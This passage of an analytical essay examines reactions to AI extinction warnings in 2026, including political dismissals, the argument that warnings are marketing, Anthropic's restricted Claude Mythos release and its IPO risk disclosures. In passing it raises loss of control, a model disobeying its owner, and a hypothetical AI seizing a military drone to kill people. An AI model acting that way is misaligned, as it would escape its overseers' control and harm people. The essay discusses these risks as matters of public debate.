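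Abrams thinks AI companies should describe the risks soberly, not hide them. But a sober description may not sound very different. In a fairly measured post, Hubinger gave a probability and called present models low-risk, but still said that AI could kill all humans. That claim is alarming even in plain language. Some of the most apocalyptic language also comes from people who dislike restrictions on technology, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who gave lectures warning of an antichrist opposed to technological progress.

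The violent attack may have discredited the warnings, but not enough to prevent the response to Coxon five months later.

### "Hoax" and other dismissals

In a series of social media posts on 14 September, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that he compared this fear to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

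The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, explained what Trump had meant. "We've all seen this movie before," he said, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He said the media get excited about a catastrophe, and everyone says that we will all be dead in ten years. This cry-wolf argument misstates Hubinger's claim, which was that there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

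Other critics had different complaints. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". The journalist Karl Bode argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the press was missing a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies that regulate American companies. Ball criticised reporters for assuming that the people who build AI must know best.

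By October some critics had turned to the content of the warning. Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, noted that Coxon had struggled when asked on a New York Times podcast how AI could wipe out humanity. Coxon admitted that it was a tough question and suggested that a future AI might take over a military drone and kill people with it, which falls far short of extinction. Interviews like this could make a warning somewhat less credible as people examine it more closely, though someone can have good reason to expect to lose to a more capable opponent without knowing which moves it will make.

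These responses show that many influential people rejected the warnings, but not that the public lost interest. Trump's posts probably raised interest in the short term, since every outlet that reported them also had to explain what he was dismissing. The posts may have more effect on who listens to the warnings. In the first days after Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Once the president had called it a hoax, Republicans had a political reason to be less open about such fears.

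Trump and some of his allies also disagreed about how regulation would affect AI companies. Trump asked why the companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while some of his allies suspected that Coxon's resignation was part of a plan to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

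## The argument that warnings are a form of marketing

Critics often say that companies warn about AI because alarm is good for business. They argue that a product capable of destroying humanity must be very powerful, and that powerful products attract investors, customers and reporters. On this view, companies and commentators gain by frightening people, and they have most reason to do it when interest in AI is flagging. Only this last claim connects the warnings to a fall in interest, and critics have done the least to support it.

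### Versions of the argument

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, focuses on investors, who have put enormous sums into AI. He thinks only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify the money. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails. But he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Jacob Coxon insisted that his resignation post was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

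In The Batch, Andrew Ng lists incentives to warn about AI, both for companies that make it and for people who don't. Companies that train large models can use fear to win rules that burden their competitors, especially competitors that let anyone download their models. Legislators can present themselves as humanity's protectors, and start-ups can sell help complying with the new rules. Ng adds that people who have warned in public may feel obliged to keep warning to stay consistent.

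Lee Vinsel aimed his idea of criti-hype mainly at academics, journalists and other critics of technology. A Vice podcast later discussed it in connection with AI. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a follow-up essay in which Vinsel complained that researchers who say they care about harm keep studying the latest hyped technology instead of the ones already hurting people. In his view, a critic can help a company sell its product without meaning to or earning anything from it.

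Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, offered a simpler explanation in June 2023. She told MIT Technology Review, in an article that The Living Library excerpted, that "ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting. If she is right, warnings can spread even when nobody is using them to market AI.

Others blame the press for trusting the wrong people. Ball thinks reporters defer to AI's builders because technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". An older study of British coverage gives them some support. More than half of the articles it covered were about new industry products, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and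 Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

But reporters have also quoted AI developers who reject the warnings. In the article that quoted Whittaker, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called them an absurd use of people's time. If warnings were plainly good for business, both men would have had a commercial reason to endorse them, since their companies also had AI to promote.

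### Whether danger makes a product sound powerful

Companies usually hide the dangers of what they sell. Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului* ("Anthropic's chief compares AI risks with those of the tobacco industry") reports that Dario Amodei made this point with a comparison to tobacco and opioid companies, which knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. People who think warnings help sell AI need to explain why warnings wouldn't also have helped sell cigarettes.

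Some warnings about AI give customers evidence of what else a model could do, unlike a warning that cigarettes cause lung cancer. A model that can help build a biological weapon must know a lot of biology. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that the capabilities needed to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines.

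This answer is less convincing for loss of control, which is central to most extinction warnings. Graham noted that customers want a model that builds their company, not one that locks them out of it. A warning that a model may disobey its owner makes it sound clever but also unreliable, and a buyer might care more about the unreliability.

AI companies' own advertisements are rarely frightening. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials advertised help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. The companies evidently don't think warnings of doom would sell AI to the public, though they could still think such warnings impress investors.

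### What journalists gain

News outlets have their own reason to print warnings, because alarming articles can draw large audiences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt collects several examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. In mid-2023 Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote that his newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had so far drawn five times as many readers as its article on best-case scenarios.

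The journalists she interviewed suggested why. Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker said people naturally pay more attention to threats. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, thought reporters also prefer critical stories because congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone to account. She also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written that sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce.

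These examples probably exaggerate the audience for alarm, because frightening articles that few people read don't get listed. Rose's comparison is better because both articles come from the same newspaper, but it covers only one pair. If every worst-case article drew five times the readers, editors would have a strong reason to print little else. Yet existential risk appeared in less than 3% of the articles in the 27-country collection that Allaham and colleagues studied. Perhaps only an occasional article draws a large audience, or perhaps editors have standards besides readership.

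Like a constant wish for attention, a constant taste for bad news can't explain why warnings come when they do.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The fullest test of the marketing argument is a dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find new security flaws in decades-old software. It gave access only to selected organisations, saying that criminals might misuse the model if it were released more widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

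Altman also had a business to promote. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that month that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win over time. OpenAI therefore hoped to compete partly by accusing a rival of exploiting fear.

Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, as Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* pointed out that May. OpenAI may have copied a tactic that worked, or it may have decided that the danger was real. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that OpenAI's updated tool scored 85.6% on a test of whether AI can reproduce known software flaws, and a later version of Mythos scored 83.8%. With such similar abilities,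 both companies had the same reason to be careful, which makes Altman's accusation less convincing but doesn't refute it.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that many organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that in early June the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. This is the closest thing to evidence that a warning increased demand for an AI product.

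The effect of the warning is hard to separate here because three things happened at once. Anthropic said the model was dangerous, it restricted access, and the model was apparently very good at its job. A bank that learned of a tool for finding holes in its software would want to use it before criminals had something similar, even if Anthropic had announced it blandly. To isolate the warning's effect, one would need an equally capable tool that a company released without a warning. OpenAI's tool can't serve as the comparison, since OpenAI restricted it too.

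Anthropic's next step also fits both readings. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company widely released a version called Fable 5 on 9 June. A sceptic could say that Anthropic spent two months frightening people and then started selling. But Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity tasks and passes such questions to a different model, as one would expect if Anthropic meant what it said in April.

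Later that month Anthropic was fighting US export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI was free to expand its partnerships abroad. Axios couldn't establish why the government treated them differently. A company that tells officials its product is dangerous gives them a reason to control it, so the warning may have reduced Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which could equally explain the different treatment. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

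### Whether investors pay for danger

Anthropic's stock market listing is the best example for the argument about investors. The company published its prospectus in October 2026, and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. The risks listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, or at most about 15%.

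The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are poor evidence of marketing, because American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. A company that believed its product might cause a catastrophe and left this out of its filing could expect lawsuits.

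The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is more revealing, because they could choose what to emphasise. They wrote that anything as powerful as AI can do harm as well as good, and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world avoid the dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* took the filing to suggest that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the risk, which is close to Ng's point about playing the saviour. Whether or not the founders believed everything they wrote, Anthropic was using the danger to distinguish itself from its competitors.

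The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range it first proposed, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading. But this doesn't show that the warnings helped. Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* quotes an analyst, Lukas Muehlbauer, who thought some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. It also lists doomsday warnings among the things that had made investors uneasy about AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, found the result disappointing because the company's market value was far below the $2 trillion once expected.

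In its prospectus, Anthropic treats its warnings partly as a liability. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* ("Anthropic goes public and warns investors"), which relays a Politico report, the company told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could damage its image and lead to investigations, lost government contracts or visa problems for its staff. Lawyers put almost every conceivable problem into such documents, so the disclosure doesn't show how large the harm is.

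OpenAI, by contrast, would not go public in 2026 because of safety questions, Altman said in September, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. If fear of AI made OpenAI's shares more attractive, that month would have been an excellent time to sell some, because Coxon's post was widely covered in the news. Altman may have had other reasons for waiting.

Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings raised any AI company's sales or value. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could at least compare the change in its share price with the change in other AI companies' prices on days when it issues a warning. If Anthropic's shares fell 3% on a day when the others fell 1%, the warning might account for the two-point difference. Researchers would need many such days, because other news also moves prices. They would also have to separate warnings from product announcements, since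 investors may only be reacting to a more capable model.

### A poor way to win over the public

Whatever investors think, the public has turned against the AI industry while its leaders have been warning about its products. Fast Company columnist Rob Walker thinks the warnings are bad branding. He notes that Apple, Google and Netflix changed people's habits by offering them something wonderful, and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a speech warning that it might ruin their attention spans.

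Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that the companies may regret their approach once they have shareholders to satisfy. It cites a CNBC count of 48 data centre projects, worth over $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. In polls, most opponents of data centres name electricity and water as reasons, so the warnings can't explain much of that total. But a company that needs local permission to build has little to gain from frightening people.

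One could reply that Altman and Amodei need investors and large businesses more than they need free chatbot users to like them. This is a reasonable defence of the marketing argument, but it also narrows it. If warnings are advertisements to a small group with money, they don't need front-page coverage, and their effect on the public's interest in AI is incidental.

The companies also haven't consistently acted as if they wanted rules that would burden their rivals. Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes OpenAI lobbying against California's SB 1047 and for a weaker European AI Act. OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Altman had publicly called for regulation, so he can fairly be accused of hypocrisy, but the lobbying counts against the idea that he issued warnings to get strict laws.

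### Whether alarm rises when interest flags

Serazio comes closest to defending the last step of the argument. He writes that the industry's sales pitch has become "more frenzied" as its finances have become more precarious. But he gives no count of warnings to compare with the finances, and the comparison would depend heavily on which financial figures one chose. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, which could be described as a crisis, but its revenue was also growing very fast, which could be described as a boom.

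Some evidence points the other way. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its latest reported revenue was running at $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $25 billion. OpenAI disputed how Anthropic had calculated its figure, but was clearly worried about the competition. Anthropic was therefore gaining ground when it issued its frightening announcement, while OpenAI was losing ground and promised a positive message. Altman also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but he wrote this just after a man had attacked his home, which gave him a much more immediate reason than sales.

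Campaigners may have become quieter too. In her Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt says that as people began to see AI as more of an opportunity than a threat, campaigners learned to avoid phrases like "human extinction" and talk about national security instead. She considers this a disguise. Even so, by her account they softened their language when the audience became less receptive. If they mainly wanted attention, we would expect them to have used stronger language.

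### People with nothing to sell

Many of the best-known warnings came from people who don't sell AI. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Coxon quit his job about ten weeks before Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history, though how much money he gave up depends on what shares he had.

People can also gain from warnings in other ways, including donations, book sales and influence. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to mention that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for much of the work on existential risk, and readers would benefit from knowing this. But she also writes that campaigners want to pause or stop AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are advertising it.

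This reply rebuts the charge that warners are selling something, but not the charge of criti-hype, which can help a company even if the critic gains nothing. Bostrom, for example, could have convinced investors that AI was immensely powerful without owning shares in any AI company.

The warnings also came before the products. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But the two men helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, and the supposed danger was a large part of the case for it. They had no chatbot to sell, but they needed to recruit donors and researchers. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so they probably didn't raise the alarm to get rich.

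### Motive and effect

A self-serving warning can be true. Someone who sells burglar alarms gains if you believe that thieves have been active in your street, but you can check with your neighbours. Amodei made a similar point to CBS News in 2025, when he said that people can already verify some of his claims and will have to wait to verify others. By the following summer, outsiders had used Mythos and could judge whether it found security flaws. Nobody can check a claim about extinction in the same way. Listeners have less evidence to go on, so the speaker's interests matter more, but those interests still don't show that the claim is false.

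Incentives can also increase the number of warnings without making anyone dishonest. A hundred researchers might hold a range of sincere opinions about AI. If reporters call the five who are most worried because they make the best stories, and donors then pay those five to speak full-time, the public will hear far more alarm even though none of the hundred has changed their mind. Checking whether the five are sincere would not explain why they became so prominent.

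Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise on the day of the listing that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Even if he keeps that promise, people may stop listening to honest warnings they have heard many times.
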